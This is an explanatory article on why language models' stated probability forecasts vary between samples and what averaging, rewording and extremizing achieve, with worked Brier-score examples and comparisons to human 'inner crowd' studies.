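# How much language models' probability estimates vary between samples, and what averaging them achieves

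## What a stated probability is and why it changes

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what should come next. People ask these models for probabilities, such as the chance that a company will list its shares this year or that a piece of code works. The model usually answers with a number, say 12%, but may give 8% or 20% when asked the same question again.

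Builders of forecasting systems commonly collect several such answers and combine them. Anyone who uses a model judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs (often those of other models), must decide whether to do the same with its judgments. Whether averaging helps depends on why the answers vary and whether they center on the correct value.

### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

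A stated probability is a number that a model writes out as its answer when a user asks how likely something is. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example question from a forecasting tournament for AI systems, about whether the government of Greenland would officially announce a date for an independence referendum before July 1, 2025 (it did not). If a user had asked a model for this probability beforehand and the model had written "7%", that would have been its stated probability.

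A token probability, unlike a stated one, is the probability that a model assigns at each step to a token in its vocabulary, which can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To get a forecast this way, the user asks for a bare Yes or No and reads off the probability of "Yes" before the model has written anything. If it is 0.03, that is strictly the chance that the model's next word will be "Yes", and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the 7%.

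When a model states a probability, the digits it writes have token probabilities of their own. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) shows how to combine these when a model writes numbers digit by digit. The probability of the answer "23" is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" given "2". A "2" counts as the answer "2" only if the number ends there, since it could also be the first digit of "20". The stated probabilities can then be averaged, using their token probabilities as weights. If a model puts 0.4 on writing "5" and 0.6 on writing "10", its average stated probability is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8%.

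Researchers turn token probabilities into a confidence in several ways. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes two methods. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, and the other shows the model its own answer and reads the probability of the token "True". *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) takes the mean over the answer's tokens. These methods can give quite different figures for the same answer.

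Another way to get a probability is to ask a model for Yes or No ten times and count the Yes answers. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* with five models on 100 events, and the forecasts were clearly less accurate than stated probabilities. One reason is that ten calls can only give multiples of 10%. A model may also pick its favourite answer every time, so one that states 70% could well answer Yes ten times out of ten. Something similar happened in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), where 300 separate requests for a single flight destination produced only two different ones, while one request for a full distribution produced 35.

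*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compared token confidence with stated confidence on factual questions, using models that are now old. The rank correlation between the two across individual questions was weak, between 0.13 and 0.38 depending on the model and the set of questions. When the questions were sorted by token confidence into ten groups, the correlation between group averages was 0.75 or more in six of the eight comparisons, but only 0.12 and 0.48 in the other two. Token confidence also tracked correctness better than stated confidence did, although it needed a threshold tuned on similar questions, and the stated confidence was only the word "certain" or "uncertain". In contrast, *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) cites evidence that chat models' stated numbers are often better calibrated than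 their token probabilities, but it lists variance under sampling as a drawback of stated numbers.

### Where the variation enters

The most obvious source is deliberate. A model first computes a score for each possible next token, and software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. With score z for a token and temperature T, the probability of token i is

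p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for four candidate tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose those four tokens are the answers 5, 10, 15 and 40 (in percent) to the Greenland question. The last two columns below then follow from their probabilities. Within-question spread means the standard deviation of one model's stated probabilities for one question, in percentage points.

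| Temperature | "5" | "10" | "15" | "40" | Average answer | Within-question spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 2.6 points |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 5.8 points |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 11.2% | 9.3 points |

Near temperature zero the answer is always 5%. So in this example temperature changes the average as well as the spread, because the less likely answers are all higher than the most likely one. Averaging a thousand answers gives a very precise estimate of a number that depends on the temperature.

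Many models write out their reasoning before giving a number, so most of the variation in a real forecast probably arises in that reasoning. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a single different word can lead two samples to different arguments. One might open with the political case for an early referendum and another with the legal steps still outstanding. When the model then gives its number, the probabilities it assigns to "5" and "40" depend on which argument it has written. In a standard model, the computation at each step is fixed and the randomness comes from the tokens drawn, so Hydari and Iqbal caution against picturing a network that explores random paths internally.

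This also limits how well token probabilities can substitute for repeated sampling. Token probabilities read after the model has reasoned cover only the answers that could follow that one chain of reasoning, and a second chain would give different probabilities.

A forecasting agent is a model that searches for evidence over several steps before stating a probability. Its estimates can also vary because each run, meaning one complete attempt including the searches, may find different evidence. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examines a company's document-search system that chooses what to search for and how many queries to issue. Because the system samples those choices, the same question can lead to different searches, and so to different evidence and answers. Identical searches can also return different evidence. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports noticeable differences between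 the results of 100 Google queries sent twice, about a week apart. Some of that difference may reflect real news, which a forecaster would want to keep.

Many experiments deliberately remove this source of variation by fixing the evidence. Aitchison and colleagues gathered the evidence once and reused it in fixed prompts, and Yang and colleagues gave every model the same articles and market prices. Such experiments probably understate how much estimates would vary for a user of a full agent.

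### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Answers often vary between runs even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token. Horace He explained the main reason in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are asking questions at that moment.

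A very small numerical difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. He requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With replacement routines that keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test, the replacement routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for a widely used serving library, built on this work.

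Outputs can vary even when a server handles only one request at a time. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, write that current serving systems still do not provide reproducibility. On one type of Nvidia processor, they got different texts from the same prompt even when the machine handled that prompt alone. They traced the problem to one software component for the model's attention step. At the 280th token, a score of 24.625 had become 24.5, which reversed the order of two candidates. The differences vanished when they switched the component off. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports another cause, also with requests sent one at a time. Servers store and reuse the computation for the beginning of a prompt, and reuse changes how much of the prompt the model processes in one pass.

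Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero, and found that accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. Runs agreed less when outputs were longer. The researchers could only guess at the cause for models run by commercial services, but a small model on their own machines, without the usual speed optimisations, gave the same output every time, which fits He's later account. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially vulnerable, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

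These rounding effects persist at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated each test 50 times and recorded the token probabilities. About 90% barely moved, and roughly 1% shifted by as much as 5%. The shifts were concentrated in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. This is because, with two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. The multiplier is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Token probabilities are therefore slightly noisy too, but at a temperature of 1 the random draw of tokens will usually cause far more variation.

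### Changing nothing, changing the wording, changing the order

A model's stated probability can change even when the user changes nothing. A resample is another independent answer from the same model to exactly the same prompt. Resamples differ by chance, and their average stabilizes as more are drawn.

Unlike resampling, rewording the question gives the model a new set of scores and so may change its long-run average answer. Yang and colleagues tested a shorter version of their prompt, a longer one and one rewritten by another model. They also asked for the probability of No and subtracted it from 100%, which should give the same forecast but may not. Changing the answer format, such as from a percentage to a fraction or a rating from 1 to 10, can also change the answer. Wording variance is the variance of a model's average answer across prompts that mean the same thing. Resampling with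 a single prompt can't reveal it. The rewordings barely changed average accuracy in Yang and colleagues' test, but individual forecasts could still have moved in both directions.

When a prompt contains several items, such as five candidates in an election or two essays for a model judge to compare, their order affects the stated probability even though the wording of each item stays the same. A user can try every order of a few items, such as both orders of two essays, but can't try every way of phrasing a question.

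### Scoring a probability

To tell whether any of this variation does harm, one needs outcomes. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Another question in Aitchison and colleagues' sample was whether Haley Stevens would announce a run for the US Senate before May 1, 2025, which she did. A forecaster who gave 80% to that and 10% to the Greenland announcement would score:

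(0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01  
Brier score = (0.04 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.025

Answering 50% to everything gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Yang and colleagues explain why counting correct calls is too crude. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who gives 60% and one who gives 100% both predict that it will happen, so they are right equally often. But the first has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.40.

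Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about a fifth of all events given a 20% probability should occur. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration and accuracy can also rank models differently. Of the 23 models that Yang and colleagues scored, OpenAI's o3 had the smallest calibration error, while GPT-5 had the best Brier score.

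A model doesn't score better on either measure by repeating itself. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and one model always answers 50% while another answers 10% half the time and 50% the other half. Every answer from either model is 20 points off, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.25. Averaging many answers brings the second model to 30%, with an expected score of 0.21, the best possible. The first stays at 50% because its mistake is shared error, which is the same in every sample, so averaging can't remove it. A user can measure the spread in a few minutes by asking again, but the first model's consistency would look reassuring, and only a record of resolved questions would reveal its error.

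## What averaging can and cannot remove, in theory

Suppose a user asks a model the same question K times and averages the stated probabilities. Let m be the average the model would reach over an unlimited number of resamples, s the within-question spread, and o the outcome, 1 or 0. Everything is on a scale from 0 to 1, so a spread of 20 points is s = 0.20. Writing p̄ for the average of the K answers, its error splits into two pieces:

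p̄ − o = (m − o) + (p̄ − m)

The piece m − o is the shared error. The piece p̄ − m is the luck of this particular batch, and it is zero on average. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(m − o)(p̄ − m), which is also zero on average because m − o is a constant. That leaves the expected square of p̄ − m, which is the variance of a mean of K independent answers. The variances of the K answers add up to Ks², and dividing the total by K divides its variance by K², leaving s²/K. So:

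expected Brier score = (m − o)² + s²/K

The model from the end of the last section answers 10% half the time and 50% the other half, so m = 0.30 and s = 0.20. If the event does not happen, a single answer has an expected score of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Averaging four answers lowers this to 0.10, and averaging more cannot lower it below 0.09. If the event does happen, the corresponding figures are 0.53, 0.50 and 0.49.

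Resampling can therefore gain at most s² on a question. Averaging five samples achieves 80% of that gain, and averaging ten achieves 90%. For a model with a spread of 5 percentage points, the maximum gain is 0.0025, which is small compared with the score of 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Part of the shared error comes from the unpredictability of the event itself. If the event has probability θ, averaging the formula over the two outcomes gives θ(1 − θ) + (m − θ)² + s²/K. The first term is that unpredictability and the second is the model's error, and averaging samples changes neither of them. *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026), a paper on designing neural networks automatically, uses a version of this formula that also allows for correlated errors.

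### Beating the average sample

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a closely related identity for combinations of neural networks. It holds exactly for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − disagreement

where disagreement means the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Take two forecasts, 60% and 90%, for an event that happened. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Each is 15 points from the average of 75%, so the disagreement is 0.15² = 0.0225. The identity gives 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625, and scoring 75% directly gives 0.25² = 0.0625.

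The proof uses the same split as before, but writes each forecast's error as the error of the average plus the forecast's difference from the average. The cross term now vanishes exactly, because differences from an average sum to zero. The forecasts don't need to be independent or come from the same model. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) also proves the result for weighted averages.

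If the event in the example had not happened, every score would have been much worse, but the gain from averaging would still have been 0.0225. A user can therefore calculate, before knowing the outcome, how much better the averaged forecast will score than the samples do on average. The gain is zero when the forecasts are identical, and Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

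The average squared error is also at least as large as the disagreement, because the squared error of the averaged answer can't be negative. If a model's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their average Brier score is at least 0.2² = 0.04, whatever the outcome. Low disagreement doesn't show that the error is low, because strongly biased networks tend to agree with each other.

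The identity and the s²/K formula describe the same effect of averaging. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, show in general that each kind of decomposition implies the other. For K independent resamples, the expected average squared error is (m − o)² + s² and the expected disagreement is s²(1 − 1/K). Subtracting the disagreement from the error gives (m − o)² + s²/K again. Because of the factor 1 − 1/K, the disagreement among a few answers underestimates the true variance on average. With two resamples, its expected value is only half the true variance. Dividing the sum of squared distances by K − 1 instead of K corrects for this.

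An individual sample can still score better than the average. In the example, the 75% average scored 0.0625, while the 90% forecast scored 0.01. This hardly matters for resamples from one prompt, since nobody can tell in advance which answer will turn out best, but it can matter a lot when averaging different models. If one model reliably gives 20% to events that don't happen and another gives them 80%, the average scores 0.25, while the better model alone would score 0.04.

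### What the guarantee needs

The outcome has to stay fixed throughout the argument. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, justify averaging with an inequality that averages the outcome as well as the forecast. In the notation used here, their inequality is

(m − θ)² < expected value of (p − o)²

where p is a single answer. If the model's random draws have nothing to do with the outcome, the right side exceeds the left by s² + θ(1 − θ). Only the s² comes from averaging forecasts. Consider a model that always answers 30% about an event with a 30% chance. The left side is 0 and the right side is 0.21, an apparent improvement of 0.21, although averaging identical answers changes nothing. The event will either happen or not, and no one gets to score a forecast against 0.3 of an outcome.

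The conclusion in Alur and colleagues still holds after the correction. When o is fixed, the average of many answers scores (m − o)² and a single answer scores (m − o)² + s² in expectation, so averaging helps whenever the answers vary. Their own example holds the outcome fixed. Whether or not the event happens, always predicting 50% scores 0.25, while tossing a coin between 0% and 100% scores 0.5 in expectation.

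The guarantee also depends on taking the ordinary arithmetic mean. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) proves it by convexity. Squared error plotted against the forecast is a bowl-shaped curve, so a straight line joining two points on it lies above the curve between them. The midpoint of that line is the average of the two forecasts' squared errors, and the squared error of their average forecast is the point on the curve directly below.

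Logit averaging converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages those, and converts the result back. As Murphy points out, the Brier score is not convex when plotted against log-odds. The curve flattens at both ends, since going from 99% to 99.9% is a big step in log-odds but barely changes the squared error. For an event that does not happen, the second derivative is negative above p = 2/3, so the curve is concave there.

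Forecasts of 50% and 99%, or odds of 1 to 1 and 99 to 1, show what can go wrong. Averaging their logits gives the geometric mean of the odds, about 9.95 to 1, or 91%. The arithmetic mean of the two forecasts is 74.5%.

| | Average score of the two forecasts | Arithmetic mean (74.5%) | Logit average (91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| Event does not happen | 0.615 | 0.555 | 0.826 |

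The arithmetic mean gains 0.060 in both rows, as the identity requires. The logit average is closer to the more extreme forecast, so it does better than the arithmetic mean in expectation only if the event's true chance is above about 83%, halfway between the two averages.

This is specific to the Brier score. The log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is convex in both probability and log-odds, so both kinds of averaging do at least as well as the average sample. Murphy also describes a practical advantage of logit averaging. When a run crashes, his system records 50%, which is zero in log-odds. If four runs give 95% and one crashes, the arithmetic mean drops by 9 points but the logit average drops by only about 4.

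The median can also have a worse Brier score than the samples do on average. If the answers are 10%, 60% and 60% and the event does not happen, the median scores 0.36, while the individual answers score 0.24 on average.

### Averaging over wordings

Resampling leaves m where it is, and m belongs to one particular prompt. Now suppose the user writes P prompts that mean the same thing and draws K resamples from each. Each prompt has its own long-run average, and these averages have a variance of w², the wording variance. If the user picks the prompts independently from the possible wordings, then:

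variance of the overall average = w²/P + s²/(PK)

The first term shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, because all K resamples of a prompt share that prompt's deviation. The second term shrinks as the total number of calls, PK, grows.

Here is a hypothetical case with made-up figures: w = 8 points, s = 4 points and a budget of 12 calls.

| Prompts | Resamples of each | Variance (points²) | Standard deviation |
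|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 64 + 1.3 = 65.3 | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 6 | 32 + 1.3 = 33.3 | 5.8 points |
| 4 | 3 | 16 + 1.3 = 17.3 | 4.2 points |
| 12 | 1 | 5.3 + 1.3 = 6.7 | 2.6 points |

The resampling term is the same in every row, so spreading a fixed number of calls over more prompts never increases the variance. Two calls with two different prompts would leave a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which is lower than a million calls with one prompt would leave.

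A variance of 65.3 square percentage points is 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, so averaging over twelve prompts instead of using one improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.006. Averaging does not remove error that all the wordings share.

Averaging over wordings is legitimate when the prompts specify the same event, the same deadline, the same rule for deciding whether it happened, and the same evidence. "Will Greenland announce a referendum date by July 1?" and "Will Greenland hold a referendum by July 1?" are different questions, and the average of their answers doesn't estimate the probability of either event. The user should also have no good reason to prefer one of the prompts. If past questions show that one prompt gives better forecasts, mixing in eleven worse ones reduces the variance but may move the average away from the truth. Twelve paraphrases from one rewriting tool may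 also all push the estimates in the same direction, in which case they are not independent and the formula overstates the benefit of averaging.

Sometimes a user can do better than picking wordings at random by choosing wordings whose biases cancel. A model that leans toward saying Yes gives too high a probability both when asked whether an event will happen and when asked whether it won't. Subtracting the second probability from 100% gives a forecast for the event that is too low. Averaging the two forecasts cancels the bias exactly if the lean is the same size both ways. Averaging over both orders of two essays does the same for a model judge that favors whichever comes first. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of how groups of evaluators make decisions, contrasts this with a judge's preference for longer answers, which remains because swapping the essays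 doesn't change their lengths.

### How many samples is it really?

When errors are correlated, extra samples bring less than their number suggests. Suppose each of k forecasts has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Arbuzov gives the variance of the average error as

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

This can't fall below ρσ², however large k becomes. Dividing σ² by it gives the effective number of samples, meaning the number of independent forecasts that would do equally well:

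effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.5, averaging any number of forecasts helps no more than averaging two independent ones. In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The random noise in their average falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel is much more consistent than any one member but almost as biased.

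The wording formula is a special case. In the hypothetical above, two calls that share a prompt have a correlation of w²/(w² + s²) = 64/80 = 0.8 across possible prompts. Twelve such calls are therefore equivalent to 12/9.8, or about 1.2, independent calls. Dividing the single-call variance of 80 by 12/9.8 gives 65.3 again.

On one fixed question, resamples scatter independently around m, as the s²/K formula assumes. Across many questions, their errors rise and fall together, because all resamples of a question share the same m − o, which is large on some questions and small on others. Aitchison and colleagues are describing this second kind of variation when they argue that a second draw from the same model adds little because it tracks the first so closely. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 35 points across questions and the within-question spread is 6 points. The correlation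 between the errors of two resamples is then 35²/(35² + 6²) = 0.97. Averaging ten resamples would be equivalent to averaging about 1.03 independent forecasts, and would improve the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.123. How strongly the errors of different models correlate is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

Giving copies of a model different evidence can also reduce the correlation between their errors. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, built a system in which three copies share half of the documents about a question and divide the other half among themselves. They motivate the design with a simple mathematical model in which each document contributes an independent error and a forecaster's error is the average over the documents it reads. Three copies that read the same documents make the same error, so averaging them gains nothing. If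 each copy reads the same number of documents as before, but a quarter of its documents are ones no other copy reads, the variance of the average falls by 17%.

That comparison holds fixed how much each copy reads. In the same model, letting every copy read the whole collection gives a variance 20% lower than dividing it up, because all documents then get equal weight. Dividing the collection therefore saves reading, but this argument alone does not show that it works better than having every copy read everything. Li and colleagues also have the copies exchange arguments and the documents behind them, which the variance calculation leaves out.

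### Whether to push an average away from 50%

People who combine human forecasts often extremize the average, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain why with the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters must say how likely it is to be the two-headed one. Each sees a flip come up heads, so each correctly answers 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice and the best combined answer is 4/5. Both forecasts are 2/3 in either case, so choosing the right combined answer requires knowing whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

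The example also shows how averages of perfectly calibrated forecasts become underconfident, meaning too close to 50%. When the forecasters see different flips and only one is tails, the forecaster who sees tails knows the coin is fair and says 0%, while the other says 67%. The average is 33%, but the true probability is 0%. When both flips are heads, the average is 67%, but the true probability is 80%.

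A common method of extremizing multiplies the average log-odds by a factor d greater than 1. For two heads from separate flips, d = 2 gives the correct result, turning odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. Alur and colleagues avoid fitting d to their own test questions by using √3 ≈ 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. This value turns 70% into 81%.

Multiplying a forecast's log-odds by a factor greater than 1 moves it away from 50%, which is not always the right reference point. Satopää and Ungar (2015) instead move forecasts away from the marginal mean, the rate at which such events usually happen. Suppose that rate is 10% and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 20%. Each has found evidence that the event is more likely than usual, so the correct combined forecast is 36%. Multiplying the log-odds of 20% by √3 lowers the forecast to 8%.

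Resamples based on the same evidence are much closer to the case where both forecasters saw the same flip. Satopää and colleagues show that forecasts based on the same information need no extremizing, and that plain averaging should work well when the forecasters' information is very similar. They find it implausible that human forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and differ only through many small mistakes, but this describes resamples fairly well.

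It isn't a perfect one, because in Satopää and colleagues' framework only the information a forecaster actually uses counts, and two chains of reasoning can use different parts of the same prompt. Runs of a forecasting agent may even find different articles. So there is probably some reason to extremize forecasts from agents that search separately, but very little for repeated samples given the same evidence.

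Another reason for extremizing does apply to resamples. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that the probability scale is compressed at its ends, so random error tends to push an average toward 50%. Suppose the right answer is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One sample triples the odds, giving 98.3%, and another divides them by three, giving 86.4%. The arithmetic mean is 92.3%, while averaging the logits gives 95%. In the last section's example, a higher temperature raised the average answer in a similar way.

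Averaging also changes calibration directly, because it makes a model's forecasts vary less across questions. A straight line fitted to outcomes plotted against forecasts has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the forecasts. Calibrated forecasts have a slope of 1, and a lower slope means the forecasts are too extreme. Averaging resamples lowers the variance but doesn't change the covariance, because resampling noise is unrelated to outcomes, so the slope rises.

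Suppose the model's long-run averages have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, and its answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 10 points. Single answers then have a variance of 900 + 100 = 1,000, and averages of ten have a variance of 900 + 10 = 910, so the slope rises by about 10%. If single answers were calibrated, the averages would be slightly underconfident, which matches the general result in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. If single answers were a little too extreme, with a slope of 0.91, averaging alone would correct them. Either way the adjustment is modest, and a user should calculate it from averages, not single answers.

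A factor as large as √3 therefore needs some other justification when the forecasts are resamples. Alur and colleagues offer one. They believe that language models hedge toward 50%, probably because of how companies train them to please human raters. Every sample would share this error, so it would be present in a single answer as much as in an average of a thousand. But not all models may hedge this way. Li and colleagues found that their system's forecasts were too high on the Yes side. On 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the best correction of this type multiplied the log-odds by 0.56 and then subtracted 0.51. It would turn a forecast of 80% into 57%, whereas the √3 rule would turn it into 92%.

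## Earlier experiments: people's second guesses and sampled reasoning

Psychologists studied whether people gain from averaging their own guesses long before anyone tried it with language models. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked 255 of them to make a second, different guess for each question as soon as they had finished, and the other 173 to do so three weeks later.

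Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 students in Leuven after preregistering their analysis. The table gives mean squared errors in squared percentage points. The last column is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a person's two guesses, which follows from the other figures by the identity in the previous section.

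| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Gap between guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 | 19 points |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 23 points |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 | 16 points |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 19 points |

In all four groups, the average was more accurate than either guess. With no delay, it improved on the first guess by about 8% in both studies. The gain is small in practice, since an error of 555 means being about 24 points off and 508 means about 23.

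Waiting three weeks before the second guess doubled the gain from averaging over the first guess in Vul and Pashler's study, from 47 to 95, but barely changed it in Steegen and colleagues' study, where it was 48 without a delay and 50 with one. In both studies, people's two guesses differed more after the delay, which makes averaging more useful. The table suggests that in Steegen and colleagues' study this benefit was cancelled because the delayed second guesses were much worse than the first ones (by 72, compared with 26 without a delay). Steegen and colleagues also recruited their two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

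### How many people is a second guess worth?

Vul and Pashler also compared a person's second guess with a guess from someone else. The expected squared error of the average of n different people's guesses has the same form as for resamples, b + v/n, where b is the squared error that the whole population shares and v is the variance between guesses from different people. Vul and Pashler fitted this curve and found the n that gave the same error as averaging two guesses from one person. It was 1.11 when the second guess was immediate and 1.32 when it came three weeks later, compared with 2 for guesses from two different people.

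Arbuzov uses these figures to split v into noise that changes from one guess to the next and a personal bias that stays the same. If a fraction f of v is noise, averaging two guesses from one person removes half of that noise and leaves b + v(1 − f/2). Setting this equal to b + v/n gives n = 1/(1 − f/2). The noise is at least 20% of v for immediate guesses and at least 49% after three weeks. On those figures, averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1/(1 − f) people, which is 1.25 people for immediate guesses and just under 2 after three weeks.

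A much larger dataset gives similar results. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analyzed 1.2 million guesses from competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects a transparent container held, and the closest guess won a share of €100,000. Because a few guesses were enormous, they worked with logarithms. They estimated that averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of this benefit came from people's guesses improving over time. When they removed that effect by averaging each person's guesses in random order, the figure dropped to about 1.5, which implies that personal bias had about twice the variance of the random noise in each person's guesses.

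The casino data also suggest that waiting between guesses helps. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when they were made at the same time, and by about 30% when they were made more than five weeks apart. People chose when to guess, so the delay may not be the whole cause of the difference. These reductions are relative to the typical error of the two guesses, not the error of the first. By the same measure, a delay also increased the reduction in both earlier experiments, from 15% to 22% in Vul and Pashler's and from 10% to 16% in the Leuven replication.

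Adding more people also has limits. The geometric mean of all the casino guesses was 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015, when over 160,000 people took part. Dillon (2021), in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, tracked the accuracy of the median forecast on a public forecasting site as more people joined. On 163 questions, the Brier score fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of this improvement probably reflects news that arrived as people joined. Dillon concluded that accuracy improves slowly beyond about ten forecasters, and now trusts a forecast from ten people almost as much as one from thirty.

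### Getting a more useful second guess

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first without a wait between them. They asked people for the dates of historical events, then told them to assume that their first guess was wrong, think about why, and guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for people who simply guessed again (Jarrett, 2009, *Unleash the crowd within*).

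Researchers dispute how much of this was due to the instruction. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024) points out that only the people who got the instruction could see their first guess. It also describes a reanalysis in which White and Antonakis reached different conclusions using other measures of accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, 285 people estimated facts about animals, such as how long a giant panda is pregnant. The average of two guesses was closer to the truth than the first guess about 52% to 54% of the time, counting ties as half. This rate did not differ significantly between people who assumed they were wrong, people who thought of two similar animals first, and people who just guessed again.

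All these experiments used quantities, but Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues studied probabilities in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*. In their new experiment, people answered questions such as whether Alexander the Great's first tutor was Aristotle or Plato, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Later, they answered the same questions and rated their confidence again. If someone first chose Aristotle with 80% confidence and then Plato with 60%, their average for Aristotle would be 60%, because 60% for Plato means 40% for Aristotle.

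Averaging improved the Brier score in this experiment and in two older datasets, even where the two ratings had a correlation of 0.85. Some improvement was inevitable because the second ratings were generally about as accurate as the first. However, keeping the more confident rating usually gave a worse score than keeping the first. On questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, the more confident answer is more likely to be wrong. Telling people to assume they were wrong reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.77 and probably increased the gain from averaging, although the uncertainty interval for the increase just included zero.

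### Sampling chains of reasoning and taking a vote

Repeated sampling of language models owes much to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, published by Wang and colleagues in 2022. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each problem, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but by only about 6 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Models have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest.

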